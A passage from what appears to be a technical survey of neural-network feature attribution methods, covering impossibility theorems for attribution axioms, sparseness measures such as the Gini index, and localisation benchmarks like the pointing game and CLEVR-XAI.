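| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The same linear rule applies at all three points, yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first at one, x₁ first at another, and ties them at the third. One might object that this function jumps to 0 when only one input is above 1, which no ReLU network can do. But the continuous function

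x₁ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

follows the same two rules and produces the same scores. It is also a sum of one-feature functions, so every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity must give these scores.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at the first two points counter-intuitive, because the output there is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. They judge the scores by how a small change in the input would affect the output. But (2.5, 3.5) correctly describes how the output rose from 0 to 6, because the first unit of x₂ added 3 and the first unit of x₁ added only 1. Someone who wants to know both the sensitivity to each feature and its contribution to the rise needs more than one number per feature.

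Full-gradients supply the extra numbers by scoring the biases too. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the sum of gradient times input. A bias acts like a weight on an additional input that is always 1, so the same rule gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

The full-gradient consists of all the input gradients ∂f/∂xᵢ and all the bias terms bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ. In the continuous function above, each of the two ReLU units has a bias of −1. Wherever both inputs are above 1, the input gradients are 3 and 1 and the bias terms are −2 and +2. These four numbers stay the same throughout the region, and 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 + 2 equals the output.

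This makes the list much longer, since a large network has thousands of biases. Full-gradients also violate implementation invariance. The networks f and g, for which DeepLIFT produced different maps, compute the same function, but one has its bias of −1 in the outer unit and the other has it in an inner unit, so their full-gradients differ.

Srinivas and Fleuret collapse the list into a single heatmap called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale the maps from each channel, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them up. The explanation again has one score per position, and they accept that FullGrad cannot satisfy both properties. The best way to collapse the list depended on the test. With absolute values, FullGrad was better than four other methods at finding pixels in ImageNet photographs that could be blacked out with little effect on the output. Without them, it was better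 at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a task where the sign of a score matters.

### Completeness, linearity and predictions about the model

People often use attribution maps to predict what a model would do if the input changed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that maps from complete and linear methods can be no better than random guessing for such questions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values, are complete and linear.

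They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as feature j increases within a distance δ of its current value. The user decides between them from the map alone, perhaps with the help of a coin flip. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision across models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for models with the second. Guessing without the map gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, and the theorem shows that no way of reading the map can make the sum larger.

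Models with a single feature are enough to show why. In each model below, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the output is linear between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the input | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Falling near the input | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

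With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for all three models. A user who takes a zero score to mean that the feature has no effect is right about only one of them. The general proof similarly starts with any desired behaviour near the input, then adjusts the slope further away until the average output over the baseline produces any desired score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a sum of one-feature functions each feature must get the score it would get alone.

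The theorem requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the interval the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain functions that behave as prescribed inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of modest size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. This is why a map of the six-pixel model does predict the effect of changing a pixel.

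Because specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst case, the theorem shows that a user cannot rely on the map, and leaves open how often the map misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. One is a calculation for the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For some baselines, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. (The proof also needs the baseline to average zero, which the statement of the result omits.)

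The other is an experiment with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the model's output would change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against the axioms than they seem, because the methods that do not satisfy completeness also failed, and changing a single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier.

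Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that such questions can be answered reliably from the gradient if the change is small enough, as they are in the table above. But in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model. No single distance works for every differentiable function, since a function can be flat at x and climb steeply just beyond it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this limitation precise. They call an explanation of a model's prediction at x informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction at x alone would allow. By this standard, the gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because changing a function in a tiny neighbourhood of x can give it any gradient at x without changing its output at any sampled point.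 SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

Both methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple. For the gradient, it is enough to know that the slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly, and for SHAP, that the trees have limited depth. These positive results are weak guarantees, because an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a very small region. The negative results show that giving up completeness would not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model or the explanation is.

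Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model many times to answer it. In their example, a user wants to know whether ten watermark pixels affect an output that cannot change faster than its inputs. With about 20,000 runs, the user would have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect larger than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method can test a specific suspicion but cannot replace a heatmap of a whole photograph.

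### Rankings of correlated features

When features are highly correlated, retraining can change which of them a model relies on, as in the example from the Quantus guidelines. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of the features can then have three properties at once. The ranking is by overall importance in a model, measured for example by the average absolute SHAP score over a dataset.

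- Faithful: feature j ranks above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every trained model.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking places one above the other.

A ranking is "complete" here if it decides every pair of features, whereas the completeness axiom concerns the sum of the scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom even when two features tie, and a ranking can decide every pair even if its scores do not add up to anything meaningful. Caraker and colleagues point out this difference. However, they misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

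The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. The proof takes two such models. Stability requires the ranking to order j and k the same way for both, so whichever feature it puts first, it is unfaithful to the model that gives the other feature the higher score.

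The assumption holds mathematically when two features play exactly the same role in the data, because swapping them inside a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. Any fixed order of the two is then wrong for half of the models. Real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, so how often the assumption holds in practice has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

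It is harder to predict how lopsided the scores will be. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, their formula predicts that the dominant feature in a group correlated at 0.9 is used in about 5.3 times as many splits as the others. In their experiments, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

The theorem does not need completeness, so it is less of a three-way conflict than its statement suggests. By the definition above, a ranking that is faithful to both models must put j above k and also k above j, which is impossible. Allowing ties does not help, because a tie fails to put j first in the model that scores it higher. Any two of the three properties can be combined only if "faithful" means that the ranking never contradicts a model's scores, since a ranking with ties can then be both faithful and stable. Caraker and colleagues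 verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but such a program cannot detect that a definition is stricter than they need.

Their remedy, DASH, relies on the weaker meaning. It trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with its variation. On simulated data with correlated groups, averaging reduced the rate at which pairs of features swapped places from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know which variables matter, but a bank explaining a refusal needs the scores of the model that made the decision. For such cases, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting those scores with a warning that they are unstable.

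### What the theorems cover

Except for the ranking theorem, these theorems cover the axioms but not localisation, sparseness or sensitivity to parameter randomisation. The ranking theorem covers none of the four, because its completeness condition differs from the completeness axiom. There seems to be no published theorem showing that sparseness or localisation, as measured on attribution maps, is incompatible with the axioms or with passing a randomisation test. The evidence for those conflicts comes from examples and experiments.

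Parameter randomisation has a small, provable conflict with the dummy and linearity axioms, though it matters little in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradient ignores the bias added at the very end of a network, so redrawing that bias leaves the map unchanged. The same follows from the axioms. A constant depends on no feature, so by dummy all its scores are zero, and by linearity adding it to a model leaves the scores unchanged. But redrawing the final bias only shifts every output by the same amount, whereas redrawing the weights changes how the output depends on the input. Stability across retraining does not conflict with the randomisation test either, because stability only concerns networks that have learned the task.

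The closest result on sparseness is in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), which proves that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. If a program shorter than the model's shortest program reproduced the model exactly, it would itself be a shorter program for the model, which is a contradiction. However, an explanation in this theorem is a second model that imitates the first, not a list of scores for one input. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) contains a theorem that sparsity-encouraging algorithms cannot be stable, but it concerns algorithms that learn models from data.

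*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if its scores point users in a direction that would change the model's decision as they want, whenever such a direction exists. It is robust if its scores vary continuously with the input. Suppose the model's output is x², and a user who can change x by at most 2 wants to raise the output by at least 1. The score must be negative when x is below −0.75, because only decreasing x works there, and positive when x is above 0.75, because only increasing x works. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both directions work.

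The theorem still holds if the user can change at most k features, though the map itself need not be concentrated on k features. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting the set of all directions that work, which can vary continuously even where a single direction cannot.

For localisation, the nearest result is an example by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The class z is either −1 or 1. The first feature is x₁ = z + η, where η is noise, and the second is x₂ = η. The second feature has no statistical relation to the class, but the model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly because subtracting x₂ cancels the noise. In a photograph, x₁ might be a pixel on the object and x₂ a background pixel affected by the same change in lighting.

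The gradient of this model is (1, −1), so half of its total size falls on x₂, which is unrelated to the class. Wilming and colleagues show that, in a more general version, the best possible classifier gives x₂ a nonzero weight whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, however weakly. Deletion tests also mark x₂ as important, because the classifier gets worse without it. If an annotator marks only features related to the class, no map of x₁ − x₂ can both stay inside the marked region and show everything the model uses. Localisation and faithfulness can therefore conflict, but only for models that use features unrelated to the class, and the proof does not show how common such features are in image classifiers.

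Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one that is statistically related to the class, so they count a nonzero score for x₂ as an error. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods with this behaviour cannot answer causal questions about the world, because changing x₂ would change the output without changing the true class. That is a good reason not to use the map to choose a medical treatment, but a map that leaves out x₂ would mislead an engineer who wants to know what will happen when the lighting changes.

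## Statistics of the map alone: sparseness

An attribution map for a photograph of ordinary size has tens of thousands of scores, too many to read one by one. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) warn in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* that an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators all want explained in simple terms. With a sparse map, the lender can name the few features that had significant scores.

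Chalasani and colleagues define an explanation as sparse if it gives negligible scores to irrelevant or weakly relevant features. The usual measures capture only how concentrated the scores are, not whether those features get the low ones.

### Counts, entropy and the Gini index

The simplest measure of sparseness is the number of non-zero scores, which is 4 for map A of the six-pixel model, 1 for map B and 2 for map C. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider this count unsuitable for most practical data because a tiny value counts as much as a large one. Adding 0.001 to every score would raise all three counts to 6.

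Counting only the scores above a threshold avoids this, but the result then depends on the threshold. The Quantus toolkit includes such a count and calls it "effective complexity", a term from Nguyen and Martínez. With a threshold of 1.5, map A scores 3, map B scores 1 and map C scores 0. Multiplying map C by 5 raises its count to 2, although the map looks the same. Nguyen and Martínez themselves define effective complexity as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the model's expected error below a chosen tolerance. Their measure requires the model, so it is closer to a faithfulness test.

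Bhatt and colleagues use entropy. They divide the absolute value of each score by the total of the absolute values, which gives each feature a share pᵢ, and define complexity as

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is 0 when one feature holds everything and ln N when N features have equal shares. (One version of the parameter randomisation test also uses entropy as its score.)

The Gini index is the most common choice. It also uses absolute values, sorted from smallest to largest as c₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ c₍N₎:

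G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ cⱼ) × (N − k + ½) / N

The last factor is large for the smallest scores and small for the largest, so G is high when the largest scores make up most of the total. Map A's sorted scores are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, with a total of 10. The sum is (1 × 3.5 + 2 × 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.25, so G is 0.50. The maximum value of G is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.83 for six pixels and almost 1 for a photograph.

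The last row of the table gives a simple version of Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness measure. It is the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when that pixel alone is set to zero.

| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero scores | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy (lower is sparser) | 1.28 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the effect of removal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

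Map B is the sparsest by every measure, although it assigns zero to pixel 5, whose removal lowers the output by 3. Map A, the only one that describes the model correctly, is the least sparse.

Two maps can have the same Gini index but different entropies. The map (1,1,1,0,0,0) has the same Gini index as map A, 0.50, but a lower entropy, 1.10.

Averaging can make maps less sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have an entropy of 0, while their average (−0.5, 0.5) has the highest entropy possible for two features. This may partly explain why Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, ranks low on sparseness in benchmarks. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heatmaps, also ranks low. To combine several maps without this effect, Bhatt and colleagues move each map towards the average, changing one feature at a time and only as long as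 the entropy falls. The result is at least as sparse as every map they started from. But the procedure does not use the model, so it cannot detect whether a change that lowers the entropy also makes the map less faithful.

### The six criteria of Hurley and Rickard

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparseness against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality of wealth, which explains their names. The last column of the table shows how each change affects the Gini index of map A, which starts at 0.50.

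| Criterion | Requirement | Example with map A | New Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | moving some score from a larger to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparseness | move 1 from pixel 1 to pixel 3 | 0.40 |
| Scaling | multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing | double every score | 0.50 |
| Rising Tide | adding the same amount to every score lowers sparseness, unless all are equal | add 1 to every pixel | 0.31 |
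| Cloning | joining identical copies of the map changes nothing | place two copies side by side | 0.50 |
| Bill Gates | once one score is large enough, raising it further increases sparseness | raise pixel 1 from 4 to 40 | 0.76 |
| Babies | adding features with a score of zero increases sparseness | add six pixels that score zero | 0.75 |

Only the Gini index met all six. The criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies as well. The criteria do not single out the Gini index among all possible measures, since *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists the PQ index as also meeting all six.

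Entropy as Bhatt and colleagues define it fails two of them. Duplicating a map's values raises its entropy by ln 2, and adding zeros leaves it unchanged. Entropy is therefore a poor way to compare maps of different resolutions unless one first divides it by ln N.

The Babies criterion makes sense for wealth but is awkward for attribution maps. Adding a black border of six pixels that the model ignores raises the Gini index of map A from 0.50 to 0.75, although the reader still has the same four pixels to consider. Chalasani and colleagues encountered this problem with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a black background. Attribution maps for these images can have a high Gini index even after ordinary training, so their main comparison is how far the index rises above that level when the training changes.

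### Why position does not count

Hurley and Rickard also require that the measure stay the same when the scores are rearranged, which they consider too basic to list among the six. So (1,1,0,0,0,0) and (1,0,0,1,0,0) have the same Gini index (0.67) and the same entropy (0.69). The first is map C, which outlines the object. The second gives half its score to pixel 4, which the model does not use. Shuffling all the pixels of a heatmap would turn it into random speckle without changing either measure.

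*Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) also uses a regional version, which adds up the scores in each square block of the image and computes the Gini index of the block totals. With blocks of two neighbouring pixels, (1,1,0,0,0,0) scores 0.67 and (1,0,0,1,0,0) scores 0.33. The regional index detects whether high scores lie together, but not whether they lie in the right place, since (0,0,1,1,0,0) also scores 0.67 even though its high scores are entirely outside the object.

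### Making the model sparser instead of the map

Suppose a second model computes h = 10x₁. It also outputs 10 for the same input, and its Integrated Gradients map is map B. Map B is therefore faithful to h, which uses one pixel, but unfaithful to the original model, which uses four. Its Gini index is 0.83 in both cases. Removing pixel 5 distinguishes the two models, because the original model's output falls to 7 while h stays at 10.

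Chalasani and colleagues made maps sparser by changing the model through adversarial training, a technique developed to protect networks against tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the input. Before each training step, the procedure changes every feature by up to ε to maximise the model's error. The model then learns from the altered example.

For a model with a single layer, Chalasani and colleagues could show why this leads to sparse maps. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model's score be w·x, the weighted sum of the features. The worst possible change lowers y(w·x) by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, so large weights make the model easier to attack. The training step then moves each weight wᵢ in proportion to

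y·xᵢ − ε × sign(wᵢ)

The average of y·xᵢ measures how strongly feature i is associated with the label. If the association is weaker than ε, the second term dominates and the weight shrinks towards zero on average. The proof assumes that these features are independent of the rest given the label. In a one-layer model, the Integrated Gradients score of a feature is proportional to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ, so a weight near zero gives a score near zero.

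They have no such proof for deep networks, but they found the same effect in experiments. The table shows how much the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps rose compared with ordinary training, and how much accuracy the model lost. For comparison, they trained models with an L1 penalty, a standard technique that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| Dataset | Gini rise, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini rise, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
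|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the two tabular datasets, for which Chalasani and colleagues used one-layer models, the L1 penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. On images, adversarial training was much more effective. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the Gini index almost four times as much as the L1 penalty did and reduced accuracy less. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as small, but the 4.7 per cent loss on Fashion-MNIST does not seem small. Maps from DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, became sparser by similar amounts on the digit and clothing datasets.

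They also connect sparseness with robustness of the map. For one-layer models, they proved that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations. The penalty sums the absolute Integrated Gradients scores for the change in the model's error between x and a nearby input. Under the worst change, every feature's change increases the error, so all the scores have the same sign and, by completeness, their total equals the increase in error. This penalty is a proxy for the difference between the maps at the two inputs, so the theorem does not quite cover robustness as researchers usually measure it.

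### The cost of relying on few pixels

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in L∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, observed the same concentration and regarded it as a weakness. They found that a few features dominate the predictions of adversarially trained models, and that adding noise to those features or covering them easily makes the models fail.

Chen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In one test, they covered up to ten squares of the image, each up to 41 pixels wide and centred on a pixel with a high gradient. They calculated the error rates for this test using only images that all the compared models had classified correctly before any squares were covered.

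| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of Integrated Gradients, single pixels | 0.633 | 0.936 |
| Gini index of Integrated Gradients, blocks of 16 × 16 pixels | 0.285 | 0.382 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Errors with white patches | 13.7% | 40.8% |
| Errors with black patches | 17.6% | 32.3% |
| Errors with grey patches | 8.3% | 10.9% |

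The Gini index rose much more for single pixels than for blocks, so most of the increase in concentration was on individual pixels within a region.

A weighted sum shows why concentration can be risky. If every pixel has independent noise with variance σ², the output has variance σ² × Σwᵢ². This is 30σ² for the original six-pixel model and 100σ² for h. If the absolute weights must sum to 10, the variance is lowest, at about 17σ², when all six weights are equal. Covering pixel 1 lowers the original model's output from 10 to 6 and h's output from 10 to 0.

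In real networks the total size of the gradient is not fixed. Adversarial training reduced it on ImageNet-100 to about 2 per cent of its former value, which protects the model against moderate noise. With medium-strength Gaussian noise over the whole image, the adversarially trained model made errors on 38 per cent of images and the ordinary model on 66 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, white patches caused errors on 41 per cent of images for the adversarially trained model and 52 per cent for the ordinary model.

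Chen and colleagues then added a term to adversarial training that keeps the direction of the model's gradient close to that of an ordinary model. At its strongest setting, this lowered the Gini index of Integrated Gradients from 0.936 to 0.701 and errors with white patches from 40.8 to 24.2 per cent. Accuracy under adversarial changes fell only slightly, from 33.3 to 31.2 per cent. But the Gini index is not a reliable guide to robustness. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model on images with patches missing, errors with black patches fell from 32.3 to 21.2 per cent, while the index barely changed, falling to 0.923.

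The damage done by patches on high-scoring pixels suggests the sparse maps are at least partly faithful and that these models depend on few pixels. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the adversarially trained model was less confident before patching, at 77 per cent on average against 97, so any disturbance could more easily change its answer.

### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

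Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, leave the model as it is and change how the method divides the output among the pixels. Their method, ERIG, follows the straight line from a black image to the input in 200 steps. At each step it computes the gradient gᵢ for every pixel and turns the squared gradients into weights:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

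It then divides the change in output during that step among the pixels according to the weights, and adds up each pixel's shares over all the steps. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. Myana and colleagues derive the formula by finding the most even (highest-entropy) weights that keep the weighted average of the squared gradients above a chosen level.

The weights at each step sum to 1, so the scores sum to the total change in output and ERIG satisfies completeness. It does not satisfy the dummy axiom, because the exponential function is always positive, so even a pixel the model ignores gets a positive weight. In the six-pixel model, the gradient is the same at every step, which makes the scores easy to calculate.

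| Temperature τ | Scores of pixels 1 to 6 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 8.84, 0.16, 0.06, 0.04, 0.86, 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 2.36, 1.58, 1.43, 1.38, 1.87, 1.38 | 0.11 |

The lowest temperature produces map B, and the highest in the table spreads the score almost evenly. The model is the same in every row, so the temperature alone determines how sparse the map is. Myana and colleagues could not derive the best value from theory. They chose 3 after testing values from 0.001 to 1,000 on image classifiers, whose gradients have a different scale from those of this small model.

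ERIG was tested on eleven networks with photographs from ImageNet and a dataset of pets. In tests that delete or restore pixels in order of their scores, it did about as well as the best competing method. On average, its localisation was about 24 per cent better than that of the next-best method, and its maps were about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input.

The stability figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two of the three measures behind it use the absolute size of the change in the map, which is small for any method that spreads the same total thinly over many pixels. The third measures the change relative to the size of the map. By that measure, ERIG was between 1.4 and 13 times as stable as the next-best method on the six ImageNet networks, but it was the least stable method on one of the five networks for pets.

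Myana and colleagues warn that a map concentrated on the object and a map concentrated on a few noisy pixels can be similarly sparse. Their main example is IDGI, which weights pixels directly by the squared gradient. The table shows some of their results for ResNet101, one of the ImageNet networks. Overlap is the area shared by the high-scoring pixels and the object, divided by the total area they cover, and averaged over 19 thresholds for a high score. The deletion score is lower when removing the highest-scoring pixels reduces the network's confidence faster.

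| Method | Gini index | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.83 | 0.021 | 0.321 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.577 |
| ERIG | 0.75 | 0.162 | 0.327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.078 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.129 | 0.514 |

IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of the six ImageNet networks and the lowest overlap on all six. Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI concentrates on irregularities in the gradient. The deletion scores do not fit this explanation well, because the pixels that IDGI ranks highest affect the network's output about as much as those that ERIG ranks highest. The low overlap also has a simpler cause, which is that Myana and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the thresholds. If a few pixels have far higher scores than the rest, hardly any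 others pass even the lowest threshold, and the map cannot cover an object wherever those few pixels lie. Comparing IDGI with Guided Integrated Gradients gives better evidence for the warning, because their Gini indices are close but their deletion scores are the best and the worst in the table.

A variant of ERIG multiplies each weight by the sign of the pixel's gradient, so that influences in opposite directions cancel along the path. On ResNet101, this raised the overlap from 0.162 to 0.251 but worsened the deletion score from 0.327 to 0.700. Both measures changed in the same directions on the other five networks. Myana and colleagues suggest that the object tends to influence the output in a consistent direction, while the background's influence varies and cancels out. If so, the variant would omit background pixels to which the network still responds.

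## Comparison with a known region: localisation

Overlap with the object is one of several measures of localisation. The signed variant of ERIG improved this overlap but worsened its deletion score. Localisation measures are easy to apply because they require no change to the input or the model, and many photograph collections already come with boxes or masks.

### Four measures

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest score. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) counts a hit if this pixel lies on an object of the class in question, or within 15 pixels of one. A method's result is the percentage of hits in each class, averaged over the classes. This result can overstate how well a method locates objects, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. On VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, always pointing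 at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent, slightly more than LRP did on one of the networks (68.1). On COCO, a collection with more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scored 27.7 per cent and the best method scored 53.8.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two measures that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum of all scores. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels in the image that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Both measures need a map without negative scores, so the software first drops the negative scores or makes them positive.

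Intersection over union, the overlap measure used in the ERIG experiments, is the area shared by the mask and the pixels scoring above some threshold, divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows all four measures for the six-pixel model, where the marked object is pixels 1 and 2 and the threshold is half the highest score.

| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of pixels 1 to 6 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
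| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Map B has two possible rank accuracies because five pixels tie for second place with a score of zero, and the result depends on how the software breaks the tie. Its intersection over union is low because it covers only half of the object. Arras and colleagues object to this measure because a classifier may well use only part of an object. Map C does not depend on the model, yet it gets a perfect score on every measure.

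Relevance mass accuracy also depends on the size of the region. A flat map scores 0.44 on an object that covers 44 per cent of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this with lift, which is the mass accuracy divided by the fraction of the image that the object covers. A flat map always has a lift of 1. In the six-pixel model the object covers a third of the image, so map A has a lift of 1.8 and maps B and C have the maximum of 3.

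### Evidence outside the region

Map A has the lowest relevance mass accuracy, although it is the only one of the three that describes the model correctly. The model gets 4 of its 10 units of output from background pixels 3 and 5, so a faithful map has to put 40 per cent of its total there. Such a map scores 0.60, and a score of 1.00 indicates an error. But a score of 0.60 does not show that a map is correct. The map (0,6,0,4,0,0) also scores 0.60, although it gives 4 to a pixel that the model ignores.

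The same problem arises with any annotated photograph, because image classifiers often use an object's surroundings. Arras and colleagues cite work in which networks failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported sheep in a green, hilly landscape that had none. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which the map for "sink" peaks on the tap. They present this as a failure, and it counts as a miss in the pointing game. But they also explain that taps and sinks often appear together, so the network may have recognised the sink by its tap, in which case the map would be correct.

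Even when methods explain the same model on the same images, comparing their scores is fair only if every method puts a smaller share of its map on the object than the model's real share of evidence there. A higher score then means a smaller error. If some methods exceed the real share, as maps B and C do, the ranking can reverse. Nobody knows the real share for ordinary photographs, so nobody can tell which case applies. Researchers have therefore built tests in which they control what the model can use.

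### Scenes with an uninformative background

Arras and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Their test set, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The grey surface is the same in every image, so it carries no information about the answer. The relevant object also changes with the question, so a method that highlights everything in the scene will do badly.

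They trained a network that answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly and compared the maps for its correct answers with masks of the object each question was about. The table gives average results for the simple questions. Large objects are those that cover at least 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy | Share of the map on any object |
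|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

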